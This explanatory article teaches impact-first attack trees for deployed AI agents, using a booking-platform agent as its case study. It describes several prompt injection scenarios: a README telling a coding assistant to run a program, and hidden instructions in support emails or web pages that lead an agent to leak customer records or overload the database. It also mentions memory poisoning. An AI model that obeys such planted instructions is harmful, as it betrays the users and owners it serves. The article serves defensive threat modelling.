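# Impact-first attack trees for deployed AI systems

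## Threat modelling, attack trees and AI agents

An impact-first attack tree is a diagram of how a particular harm could happen in a particular computer system. The analyst starts with something worth protecting, such as a customer database, and a harm that could happen to it, such as the records leaving the company. The analyst then works downwards, asking what would have to happen for the records to leave, what general methods someone could use to make that happen, and which channels in this system would allow those methods. Attack trees originated in ordinary computer security in the 1990s. Researchers have recently applied them to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands, sending messages or changing files.

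There are long lists of attacks on AI systems, and each entry is a kind of attack that someone has shown to work somewhere. Whether that attack could get into a particular system and do damage there depends on how the system is built and configured. The impact-first tree is a method for determining this one system at a time.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, through attack or accident, and deciding what to guard against. Zeng's university lecture *Threat Modeling* (2017) divides the work into characterising the system, identifying its likely attackers and the parts they can reach, and identifying the threats. The terms "vulnerability", "threat" and "harm" have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. UNC's lecture *Intro to Threat Modeling* (2025) illustrates them with a wall that holds back water. The crack in the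 wall is a vulnerability, the water that might overflow or bring the wall down is a threat, and getting wet or drowning is the harm.

Designers cannot deal with every threat, so they have to leave some out. Zeng gives the example of earthquakes, which call for different treatment in California and in Pennsylvania. He also describes a server that runs several network services behind a firewall that blocks every port except the one for web traffic. The owner may have left other services running by mistake, with weaknesses that attackers are exploiting elsewhere, but outsiders can reach only the web service as long as the firewall holds.

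### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Whether a path exists depends on how the parts of a system connect, so the work usually begins with a drawing of the system. In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his textbook on threat modelling, Shostack (2014) has the analyst first make this drawing, typically a data flow diagram, and then go through an attack tree, asking whether each node affects the system in the drawing. A data flow diagram contains processes (running programs), data stores, outside parties, and arrows showing how data flows between them.

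In a diagram of a small booking website, a box on the left represents the customer, an outside party. A circle in the middle represents the web application, a process, and a pair of parallel lines on the right represents the database, a data store. An arrow marked "booking request" runs from the customer to the application, and another marked "new booking" runs from the application to the database. Return arrows carry available dates to the application and a confirmation to the customer. The analyst draws a dashed line between the customer and the application to mark a trust boundary, a place where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. A customer can type anything into a booking request, so the application has to check whatever crosses the line before acting on it. The arrow from the application to the database calls for less suspicion because only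 the application holds the database password.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines a trust boundary more generally as any place where content, authority or state moves between parties with different privileges or different assumptions about trust. In the booking drawing, the analyst can see that the owner stands to lose the contents of the database, and can trace every route by which an outsider's data might get there.

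### Schneier's attack tree

An attack tree arranges such routes by what they achieve. In *Attack Trees*, an article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root, by convention the top of the tree, and the ways of achieving it underneath. Each of these becomes a subgoal with its own branches, down to single actions at the leaves. The branches under an OR node are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while those under an AND node are steps that the attacker must all complete.

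His example is a safe. A thief can open it by picking the lock, cutting it open, arranging for a faulty installation, or learning the combination, so the root is an OR node. Learning the combination is also an OR node, because the thief can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. One way to get it from a person is to eavesdrop, which is the tree's only AND node because the thief must both listen to a conversation and get somebody to say the combination during it.

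The simplest use of the tree is to mark each leaf possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any branch is, and an AND node only if every branch is. Schneier's (1998) patent *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, filed in December 1996, marks the same safe this way. Eavesdropping is impossible in that example because it requires a thief both to listen to the conversation and to get someone to state the combination, and the thief can do only the first.

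The patent also gives a cost for every leaf, and records which of them require special equipment:

| Leaf | Parent node | Cost | Special equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | Open the safe (OR) | $10,000 | Yes |
| Pick the lock | Open the safe (OR) | $30,000 | Yes |
| Have the installer fit it improperly | Open the safe (OR) | $100,000 | No |
| Find the combination written down | Learn the combination (OR) | $75,000 | No |
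| Threaten someone who knows it | Get it from a person (OR) | $20,000 | No |
| Bribe someone who knows it | Get it from a person (OR) | $60,000 | No |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | Get it from a person (OR) | $100,000 | No |
| Listen to a conversation | Eavesdrop (AND) | $20,000 | Yes |
| Get someone to say the combination | Eavesdrop (AND) | $40,000 | No |

The cost of each node is calculated from the costs of its branches. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, since the attacker pays for every step. The attacker can choose between the branches of an OR node, so it costs as much as the cheapest one. Eavesdropping is an AND node and costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. Getting the combination from a person is an OR node whose branches cost $20,000, $60,000, $100,000 and, for eavesdropping, $60,000, so it costs $20,000. Finding the combination written down would cost $75,000, so the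 cheapest way to learn it is to get it from a person for $20,000. The branches of the root cost $10,000, $30,000, $100,000 and $20,000, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open for $10,000.

A thief without special equipment cannot cut, pick or eavesdrop, so the cheapest attack available costs $20,000. In the patent, that attack is a threat, and bribery costs $60,000. The prose of the 1999 article reverses the figures, with bribery at $20,000 and threats apparently at $60,000. This changes which attack is cheapest without equipment, but not the values higher in the tree. The article then considers a countermeasure in which the owner pays the person who knows the combination more, raising the cost of a bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack without equipment then rises to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs. The higher salary does not raise the cost for a thief who owns a cutting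 torch, who can still open the safe for $10,000 on the patent's figures.

An analyst can label the leaves with attributes other than cost, and each attribute needs one rule for necessary steps and another for alternatives. UNC's lecture uses the example of whether the owner will detect an attack. If every step is necessary, detecting one step is enough to detect the attack. If the steps are alternatives, the attacker will choose one that goes unnoticed, so detection is certain only when the owner would detect every alternative. The lecture also lists "false sense of accuracy" among the drawbacks of attack trees, and Schneier says that the numbers for the safe are purely illustrative.

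Analysts have to investigate a system before they can give the leaves of its attack tree real numbers, or even mark them "possible". In the patent, Schneier describes an analyst deciding whether a thief could find a safe's combination written down. If the manual for handling the safe forbids staff to write it down, the analyst marks the leaf impossible. Interviews might then reveal that some staff ignore the manual and keep the combination in their desks, which makes the leaf possible. Everyone in the trade knows that people write combinations down, but the analyst needs the interviews to establish whether a thief could use that fact in this office.

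The tree can also show that an owner is guarding the wrong thing. Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. The attacker's goal is to read an encrypted message. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but breaking the encryption was among the least attractive branches on the tree, because an attacker could record keystrokes, watch the screen or guess the passphrase. Doubling the key length from 1024 to 2048 bits would not have prevented any of these attacks.

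The patent uses leaves marked "unknown attack" for attacks the analyst has not thought of. These leaves sit only beneath OR nodes, and their value depends on how long the analyst has searched. Shostack is more concerned with attacks that the analyst considered and ruled out. He advises marking those nodes, say with an "I" for impossible, and keeping them in the tree so that later readers can see that someone considered them. He adds that an attack worth putting in a tree will generally be prevented only in the context of a particular project. A general tree for safes can therefore list the ways in, but someone still has to check which of them a particular safe prevents.

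The choice of root is partly a matter of taste. Schneier uses the attacker's goal. Shostack recommends an attacker's goal or a "high-impact action", and notes that some trees start from a bad state of the system instead. An impact-first tree starts from the harm to the owner, which has the advantage of including harms that no attacker caused. Schneier's patent already allowed for this. It treats safety as "the security of a system with entropy as the attacker" and analyses accidents with the same method.

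An analyst can do the arithmetic on an attack tree correctly and still be wrong that the actions at the leaves would produce the harm at the root. Mantel and Probst (2019) point out in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* that attack trees at first had no formal semantics, or exact definition of what a tree means. Researchers later supplied several, but these deal with the actions at the leaves and the logic between them, and in Mantel and Probst's view they do not satisfactorily explain how the attacks relate to the goal at the root.

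### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that acts on its output. The software gives the model tools, such as a command line, a web browser, a database connection or an email account, and runs them when the model's output calls for them. It keeps a memory of earlier steps and sometimes of earlier sessions. It also adds outside content, including web pages, documents and messages, to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The tools run with permissions, in the form of somebody's passwords, file rights and accounts. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of such systems, describes the result as a loop in which the system plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state, then repeats until it has met the goal, exhausted its budget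 or refused.

The drawing of the booking website changes when the owner connects an agent to the support mailbox and allows it to query the database and send replies. It gains an arrow from the customer across the trust boundary to the agent, another from the agent to the database, and a third from the agent back out to the internet. The web application treated whatever the customer typed as data to store, such as a name or a date. The agent puts the customer's email in the same context as the owner's instructions, and a language model does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process.

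Prompt injection exploits that confusion. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types input designed to override the instructions the developer gave the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read while doing a task for somebody else, such as a web page or an email attachment. The attacker need not be a user of the system, because the person who asks the agent to summarise the page unknowingly triggers the attack.

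Dehghantanha illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant that can browse the web and run shell commands. A user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file, the introductory notes that come with most software, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a certain program. The assistant reads the README, the line enters its context, the model calls the shell tool, and the attacker's program runs on the user's machine. The attack succeeds only because the system trusts retrieved text and nothing checks the command before it runs. Without the shell tool, the README might still spoil the assistant's answer, but the program could not run.

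This is why an injection that would only be embarrassing in a chatbot can lead to theft in an agent. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything executes it. Memory adds to the risk because, as Truong-Le and colleagues observe, an attacker can insert an instruction in one session that stays in the agent's memory and takes effect when a later task recalls it.

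Filters and specially trained models can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) argues that current defences cannot eliminate it. The paper compares an injected prompt to injected code, which runs with whatever powers its host program has. If this is right, nearly every agent that reads outside content is open to prompt injection, so knowing that a particular agent is vulnerable tells its owner little. The owner needs to know what an injected instruction could reach.

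MATRA, short for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, is a method for assessing the risks of deployed AI systems. Tim Van hamme and colleagues at KU Leuven developed it with researchers at IBM, the CISPA Helmholtz Center, Imperial College London and Singapore's A\*STAR, and published it in May 2026 ahead of a security workshop in Lisbon that July. Its four stages are system analysis, impact assessment, attack tree construction and risk quantification. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, lists the assets and asks the owner how bad the loss or corruption of each would be. The analyst then uses published catalogues of attack techniques to build a tree from each serious harm down to specific channels, and scores the result. Van hamme and colleagues have tried the method on one agent, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, which they modelled as used by a developer who runs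 a small booking platform. They relied on expert judgement to rate likelihoods on a coarse scale, and they leave systems of several cooperating agents to future work.

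## Threat classes and attack paths

Each entry in the catalogues that MATRA draws on is evidence that a technique, also called a threat class, exists. An attack path is a claim that a particular threat source, such as a dishonest customer, can harm a particular asset, such as the booking database, through one specific system as its owner has configured it. The owner can close a path by revoking a password or open one by installing a plugin, but neither action changes the catalogue entry.

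### What the catalogues contain

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems with the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Version 2026.07 of the data file, MITRE ATLAS (2026), lists 16 tactics, the aims an attacker pursues at different stages. They include reconnaissance, initial access, stealing credentials, exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and staging an attack on it, for instance by poisoning the model or crafting data to feed it.

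Each tactic covers several techniques, and each technique's entry lists its name, a description, the kinds of system it applies to, any counterpart in ATT&CK and a maturity grade. MITRE introduced the grade in September 2025, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Cunningham's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity.

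Acquiring public AI artifacts, a technique graded "Realized", means searching cloud storage and code repositories for the models, data and settings that a victim uses. Searching journals and conference papers for the victim's methods is graded only "Feasible". An attacker can do either without touching the victim's system, so the data flow diagram may have no element to attach these techniques to.

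The catalogue is growing quickly. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. An unsigned web page titled *MITRE ATLAS* lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0, which came out between that edition and the July 2026 file.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes shorter lists in order of priority. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published in August 2026, explains each risk, gives attack scenarios and mitigations, and maps the risks to other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven are compromised suppliers, poisoned data or models,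 runaway use of resources (which OWASP calls "unbounded consumption"), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes used to retrieve text, and careless handling of model output.

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project published a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The first entry is agent goal hijack, and its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden prompts extract data. The second is tool misuse, with Amazon's coding assistant Q as the example, and the third covers agents that use leaked credentials to act far beyond their intended scope.

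*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and sorts the threats by severity and by the type of system they apply to, such as a chatbot, an agent or a model that retrieves documents. It also considers design choices, such as where the model's input comes from and which resources the model can use. A chatbot's owner can therefore skip the attacks that apply only to agents. But two agents of the same type can still differ in one password or plugin, and that difference might determine whether customer records can leave the system.

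### The conditions for a path

In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues model, the developer gives OpenClaw instructions over the messaging service Telegram. The agent reads and answers support messages through an email plugin, and runs shell commands to look up data in the production database. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records sends a support email with instructions hidden in the attachment, for example as invisible characters. The agent reads the attachment, queries the customer table and sends the results out, all in a single turn.

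The theft depends on five conditions:

- The customer has access to something the agent reads.
- The customer's text enters the model's context.
- The agent has permission to query the records.
- The records have a route out.
- No control stops the attack along the way.

An analyst can test each condition by imagining the system without it.

**Access.** Suppose the developer disconnects the mailbox and answers support email personally. The customer can still write, but the agent no longer reads the messages, so the customer has lost this attack path. Others may still have one, such as the author of a web page that the agent visits. Dehghantanha classifies attackers by their access: outsiders who use the system as any user would, people who control content it reads, suppliers of its components, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service it relies on. Van hamme and colleagues keep a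 threat source in the analysis only if it has a credible motive and a viable way to reach the system, so disconnecting the mailbox may rule out some sources but not others.

**A channel into the context.** An email plugin might pass on the body of a message but discard the attachments, so instructions hidden in an attachment would do nothing. The analyst has to trace the text through the diagram to find this out, and some channels are easy to miss. For example, a customer could type instructions into a "special requests" box on the booking form. The web application would store them in the database, where they would do nothing until the agent ran a query that returned that row.

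**Permission.** The harm an attack can do depends on what the agent can do with the tools and credentials it can reach, whatever the developer intended. If the agent had no database password, the instructions could still change the wording of its reply, but it would have no records to send. In the modelled deployment, a settings file in the agent's workspace contains the production database credentials and keys for outside services. A developer who only asks about the latest sign-ups has therefore still given the agent the means to read every customer's details.

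**A route to the harm.** The harm here is disclosure, so the attacker has to get the records out of the system. Van hamme and colleagues find that the agent could upload them with a shell command, email them, or put them into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. The Telegram app would then fetch that address without anyone clicking. Blocking uploads from the shell leaves the other two routes open. Some harms don't require data to leave the system. For example, an attacker who wants to corrupt the bookings needs only an agent that can write to the database.

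An attack path is open only if no control stops it, and a control counts only if it acts on that path. Giving the agent a read-only database account is a sensible precaution, but it does nothing against this theft, which only involves reading. Restricting outgoing email to approved addresses would block one route, and removing suspicious links from the agent's replies would block another. Controls also differ in reliability. An agent cannot use a password it does not have, whereas a filter for injected prompts leaves the path open and only lowers the odds of success, so analysts then score likelihoods.

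Dehghantanha's survey lists typical preconditions for each family of attack, and an analyst can check these against a particular system. The right-hand column gives the results of that check for the booking deployment as Van hamme and colleagues describe it.

| Attack family | Typical precondition | Booking deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | User input, or content the attacker can reach | Customers can email the agent, and it browses the web |
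| Document retrieval | Ability to change the document collection, or unvetted sources in it | No separate document collection listed |
| Tools | A tool is present and checks its input poorly | Shell commands run without a sandbox (an isolated environment) |
| Outside services | Credentials that allow too much | Database credentials and service keys in the workspace |
| Memory | The agent can write to its memory | Long-term memory persists between sessions |
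| Several agents | Open message channel, weak authentication | Only one agent |
| Supply chain | Trust in plugins and other components | The email plugin comes from the community |

Meeting a precondition does not complete an attack path. An attacker may be able to plant an instruction in the agent's memory, for example, but the analyst still has to work out who could put it there, which later task would recall it, and what the agent would then do.

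### The same technique in a chatbot and an agent

An internal chatbot might answer questions from a staff handbook by retrieving passages and writing text, with no other tools. Indirect prompt injection applies as a threat class because the chatbot puts documents in the model's context. An outsider has no attack path if only the personnel department can edit the handbook. But if the company adds customer complaints to the collection, an outsider can insert instructions in a complaint and cause the chatbot to give staff wrong answers.

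Van hamme and colleagues note that in a read-only system, attacks on integrity can only alter the text that the user sees, so the damage may end there. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, similarly observe that many failures of a standalone model end at its output unless a person or another component acts on it. People do act on it, for example when an employee completes the attack path by paying an invoice into the account number that the chatbot supplied. The analyst should also check that the whole system is read-only, because a chat window that loads images from web addresses in the chatbot's answers could leak confidential passages in the same way as the Telegram app.

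The same technique can do much more damage when the agent has shell access. In another scenario from the OpenClaw study, the developer asks the agent to research a web page that contains a hidden instruction to run a database query pairing every booking with every other booking. The agent runs the query from the shell, the database runs out of connections and processing power, and the booking site goes down for all its customers. The same page could deceive the handbook chatbot just as thoroughly, but the chatbot couldn't run the query.

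### Techniques without a path, and paths without an attacker

Baek and colleagues describe attacks in which an intruder alters the messages that agents send each other, or in which several agents collude to create a false consensus. Researchers have made some of these attacks work, but none has a path in the booking deployment, which has only one agent. A technique can also have a path to one harm but not another in the same system. Van hamme and colleagues' trees for corrupted data omit methods of extracting data, and their trees include queries that require heavy computation only where the harm is an outage of the booking site.

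A finding that no attack path exists holds only while the fact behind it remains true. For example, if the developer adds a second agent to handle refunds, the two agents will exchange messages, and the analyst will have to reconsider attacks that were previously irrelevant. Shostack's advice to keep impossible nodes in the tree is useful here, especially if the analyst records why each one is impossible.

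The opposite case is a path to serious harm that nobody has attacked. Van hamme and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells the agent to cancel any booking unpaid for more than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking must be unpaid, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

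The five conditions still apply with small changes. The source is accidental, the channel is an ordinary request from the owner, and the agent has permission to change the bookings. The harm follows directly because the website and the payment software use the same database, and nothing checks the command before it runs. A read-only database account would prevent this harm, although it did nothing against the theft.

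An analyst working only from ATLAS would struggle to find this path, because the definitions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is" and here there is no adversary. OWASP's list comes closer with excessive agency, since the agent had more power over the bookings than it needed for most of its work. In an impact-first analysis, the analyst lists "booking records corrupted" before asking who or what might corrupt them.

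### The case for working with classes

Owners still need the catalogues. An analyst can look for a path only if somebody has thought of the technique, and few people would guess that a messaging app could leak a database by loading an image. The catalogues collect such discoveries from many systems, and an owner with one agent and no history of attacks could not assemble anything comparable. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 list for language models, and that the project tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents for the first time.

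The catalogues also give people a common vocabulary. A tester who reports "indirect prompt injection" and the engineer who has to fix it can look up the same entry. The links between ATLAS, OWASP and CWE help teams that use different lists.

The strongest reason to keep using threat classes is that they can warn of an attack before anyone has tried it on a given system. Prompt injection has topped all three editions of OWASP's list of risks for language models. It did so in 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The low count might mean that experts overestimate the danger, but it might also mean that attackers have had few agents worth attacking, or that victims did not notice or report attacks. It is therefore risky for an owner to wait for the incident record to settle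 the question.

Excessive agency ranks third. Michael Bargury says in the OWASP announcement that expert opinion and the incident record agree more closely on it than on any other risk. He is the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, his advice that owners should limit what a deceived agent can reach before it acts is close to the reasoning behind an attack path.

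Owners cannot use a ranking to decide which risk to deal with first in their own system, because a risk's position reflects many deployments together and each system differs from the average. Unbounded consumption is further down OWASP's list, but a query that exhausts the booking platform's database could stop all business.

### Documented and demonstrated threats

Catalogues and surveys also contain threats that nobody has yet carried out against a working agent. Baek and colleagues examined this gap in September 2026. They derived 32 threat families from 66 studies published since 2022 and labelled each by the part of the system affected (S), the boundary where the attack enters or spreads (B), the security property it violates (P), and the arrangements of agents in which researchers have tested it (A). They write this as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩.

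The labels make it easier to see that two attacks can enter at the same boundary and do different damage, but they do not describe an attack path. Baek and colleagues state that the labels are not in chronological or causal order, and that a single attack need not involve every label for its family. An analyst could know all four labels for memory poisoning and still not know whether a customer of the booking platform could poison this agent's memory.

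The 22 studies selected to show what researchers had demonstrated each carried out at least one concrete attack on an agent and released some code, data or other material for inspection. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), memory poisoning or attacks through tools. Fewer studies dealt with compromise that lasts from one session to the next, attacks on human oversight or failures of governance. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Seven of the 22 also tested a defence.

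These numbers do not prove that researchers have neglected the other threats, because the requirement for public material excluded studies that may have demonstrated them. Baek and colleagues say that their findings describe the selected studies and not the whole field. Still, a threat listed in a catalogue may be supported by a well-tested attack or only by a plausible argument. ATLAS's maturity grades are useful because they record some of that difference.

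A result demonstrated in one system may also not hold in another. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of agents that pass messages among themselves. In AiTM, an attacker intercepted the messages, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. In MAMA, one agent tried to extract personal data from another, and chains were among the arrangements that leaked less. The results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different harms. Whether a chain of agents is safe therefore depends on the attack and the harm being considered.

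Baek and colleagues separate three results that researchers often report as "success". In model compromise, the attack changes what the model writes. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. In system impact, it causes a harmful or unauthorised change that someone can verify. A high rate of model compromise is weak evidence of system impact, because a missing permission or a blocked route could still prevent the harm.

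AgentDojo, one of the test suites they review, is fairly similar to the booking example. It has 629 security cases in simulated email, banking, travel and office environments, and it checks whether an injected instruction achieved the attacker's goal. However, those environments have their own tools, permissions and controls. Van hamme and colleagues derived the customer's path from OpenClaw's documented capabilities and their own judgement. The developer could test this path by sending the malicious email to a copy of the deployment filled with invented customer records and checking whether any leaked.

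## Assets and impact scenarios

An asset is anything in a system, or reachable from it, whose loss, alteration or unavailability would do harm. An impact scenario is one such harm to one asset, and each scenario becomes the root of a tree. The list of assets therefore determines which trees the analyst builds. If the developer of the booking platform lists only the database, the analyst will study how records could leak, become corrupted or go offline. The analyst will not build a tree for an agent that emails customers a link to a fake login page, because the customers are not on the list.

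### What counts as an asset

The data flow diagram is the natural place to look for assets, but not everything in it is one. Microsoft's *Security Briefs*, a magazine column on threat modelling, warns against treating a web server as an asset just because it appears in the diagram, and reserves the word for things that an attacker wants to read, tamper with or stop the owner from using. On the booking platform, that means the booking records and not the web application that handles them.

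Asset lists for machine learning systems tend to be longer because they cover how developers make a model as well as how people use it. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) follow a model from its first requirements to its maintenance after release. Their method, STRIDE-AI, adapts STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat. They sort assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, and cover data, models and artefacts in detail. The data assets include raw data, labelled training data and the model's outputs. Trained and deployed models are separate assets, and the artefacts include the hardware design. For each asset, the analyst asks what it should do, how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate.

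Mauri and Damiani's worked example is a solar energy company that uses machine learning to predict equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign their readings, the company adds labels, and the labelled data goes to an outside platform for training. An attacker might tamper with the training data by inserting false readings or changing the labels, and both attacks appear in the research literature. Mauri and Damiani delete the branch for false readings because the readings are signed. They keep the branch for changed labels because the company adds the labels after the devices have signed.

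*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), defines assets more broadly as valuable objects that need protection, including some that are valuable only because they protect or lead to other assets. For example, a thief needs both an encrypted file of customer details and its key to read the details, so the analyst lists both as assets. A model's test results also count, because an attacker can use them to find where the model performs badly.

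Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also record what an attacker could do to each asset, which they call a capability. Capabilities can be more specific than "compromised". For instance, many websites retrain a model on material from their users, so an attacker might be able to add to the training data without being able to read or change the rest of it.

Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, separates business assets from system assets. Business assets are things like information and processes, while system assets are the software, hardware, people and facilities that support them. An attacker exploits a system asset to harm a business asset, for example by querying a model's public interface until the answers reveal some of its training data. Karagjaur lists seven assets of each kind and maps 24 variants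 of attack onto them. The business assets are:

- training data
- input data
- numerical representations of the input, called embeddings
- the model's parameters
- the temporary data it produces while running
- intellectual property
- the development process.

Karagjaur checked the list of system assets against Mistral Small 3.1, a language model anyone can download, and found six of the seven fully represented. This is some evidence that the list suits language models in general. It does not help much with the booking platform, because none of the seven business assets is a customer database or a messaging account.

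MATRA's list of assets for the booking platform includes the database and the messaging accounts but not the training data or the model's parameters, because the developer rents access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and holds neither. A company that trained its own model would need to list both. The right assets therefore depend on what the owner has and could lose, so an analyst can use a standard list only as a reminder of things to consider.

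### Two procedures called asset-centric

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call their method "asset-centric", and Van hamme and colleagues begin MATRA with an "asset-based impact assessment", but the two methods use assets differently.

In Intel's method, the analyst examines the product once and reuses the result. For every asset, the analyst records which capabilities an attacker could gain through the weaknesses already found. When a component comes from outside, such as a model that another company trained, the analyst cannot inspect how it was made. The analyst instead records assumptions about it and the reasons for them, such as the supplier's reputation or documents showing where the component came from.

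The analyst then breaks each known attack into the capabilities it requires. One of the paper's examples is a backdoor in an image filter that blocks offensive adverts. The attacker has to get images with a hidden pattern, labelled as harmless, into the filter's training data and submit an offensive advert that contains the pattern. If the record shows that an attacker could do both, the attack is in scope. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst compares its requirements with the same record and does not need to study the product again.

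The matching is mechanical enough to automate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are building a database of attacks for this purpose, and a tool called ThreatFinderAI already automates parts of asset-centred modelling. However, the published procedure accepts an attack if each requirement matches some recorded capability, even if those capabilities belong to different people. For example, a data supplier might be able to plant the images while only an advertiser can submit the advert. The paper advises recording which attacker could gain each capability, and the analyst still has to use that information before calling the path open.

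MATRA works backwards from harms and produces a tree for each one. Intel's method produces a list of attacks that could work against the product, and the owner still has to decide how much each one matters. This suits a company that sells one AI product to many customers, because the company cannot know what each customer stands to lose. The booking developer has one agent and knows the business, so starting from harms makes sense. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who developed Intel's method, recommend combining it with others that work down from an attack.

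### The booking deployment and its assets

The developer works alone and sells the booking service to other businesses. OpenClaw runs on the developer's workstation, and the developer typically asks it to check the latest sign-ups or put a fix on the test version of the site. Besides using Telegram, email and the shell, it can browse the web, edit files and search its long-term memory, all without anyone confirming each step. OpenClaw can confine shell commands to a sandbox, but this is off by default and the developer hasn't turned it on.

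The PostgreSQL database that the agent queries also serves the website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard. It is the only authoritative record of customers, bookings and invoices, so a bad command from the agent can affect the whole business.

Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets in the diagram of this deployment:

- the credentials for outside services
- the messaging accounts
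- the files in the workspace, including the product's source code
- the conversation history and long-term memory
- the agent application itself
- the production database
- the platform's end users.

The agent application is an asset because an attacker could gain from changing its settings, for instance by switching off a security control. This holds even though it looks like the kind of diagram element that Microsoft's column warns against. The end users are an asset because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, and an attacker who controlled the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

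### Choosing the threat sources

A threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Van hamme and colleagues choose theirs from a taxonomy they adapted from SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. Individuals may be outsiders, insiders or privileged insiders, and organisations include competitors, suppliers, partners and customers. The non-adversarial sources are accidents, such as a user's mistake or the failure of an automated process.

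The taxonomy describes an adversary by capability, intent and targeting. Intent and targeting decide which sources stay in the analysis, and capability matters later, when the analyst estimates how likely each vector is to succeed. For an accident, the analyst considers its likelihood and the range of its effects. Four sources remain for the booking platform:

| Threat source | Place in the taxonomy | Capability | Way in |
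|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Organisation | Low | Support email |
| Competitor | Organisation | Moderate | Email or web pages with hidden instructions |
| Opportunistic outsider | Individual | Low to moderate | Web pages the agent visits |
| Accident | Non-adversarial | Not assessed | The agent's own use of its tools |

Van hamme and colleagues consider the malicious customer the most realistic adversary, because customers have a legitimate reason to write in and an attack requires little skill. They also recommend always including an accidental source when an agent can use tools on its own. This category fits a mistaken command well, but it is a poorer fit for an agent that deliberately works out a harmful route to a legitimate goal.

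The selection leaves out suppliers, which is questionable. Whoever maintains the community's email plugin could publish an update that copies every support message, so only a lack of motive could justify excluding that person. An analyst would do well to record the reason for dropping each source, because it may no longer hold when the developer installs another plugin.

### From assets to scenarios

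The analyst next asks the owner how bad it would be for the business if a given source compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the asset, integrity that nobody changes it improperly, and availability that it is there when someone needs it. The owner answers on a scale with three grades:

- **Low:** the disruption, financial loss or damage to reputation is limited, and recovery is quick.
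- **Moderate:** the losses are noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- **High:** the disruption is major or the losses are significant, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible.

The ratings do not distinguish between attackers, since a leak does the developer the same harm whoever causes it. Confidentiality and integrity each have separate ratings for attacks and accidents, while availability has one rating for both. The analyst turns the answers into scenarios, each naming an asset, a property and a concrete harm. The table lists the nine scenarios for the booking platform with their ratings.

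| Asset | Property | Impact scenario | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Confidentiality | Keys for outside services leave the system | High | Low |
| Messaging accounts | Integrity | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High | Moderate |
| Workspace files | Confidentiality | Source code or secrets leak | High | Not rated |
| Memory | Integrity | False or malicious content enters long-term memory | Moderate | Moderate |
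| Database | Availability | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High | High |
| Database | Confidentiality | Customer details and booking records leave the system | High | Not rated |
| Agent application | Integrity | A change of settings weakens security controls | High | Moderate |
| Database | Integrity | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High | Moderate |
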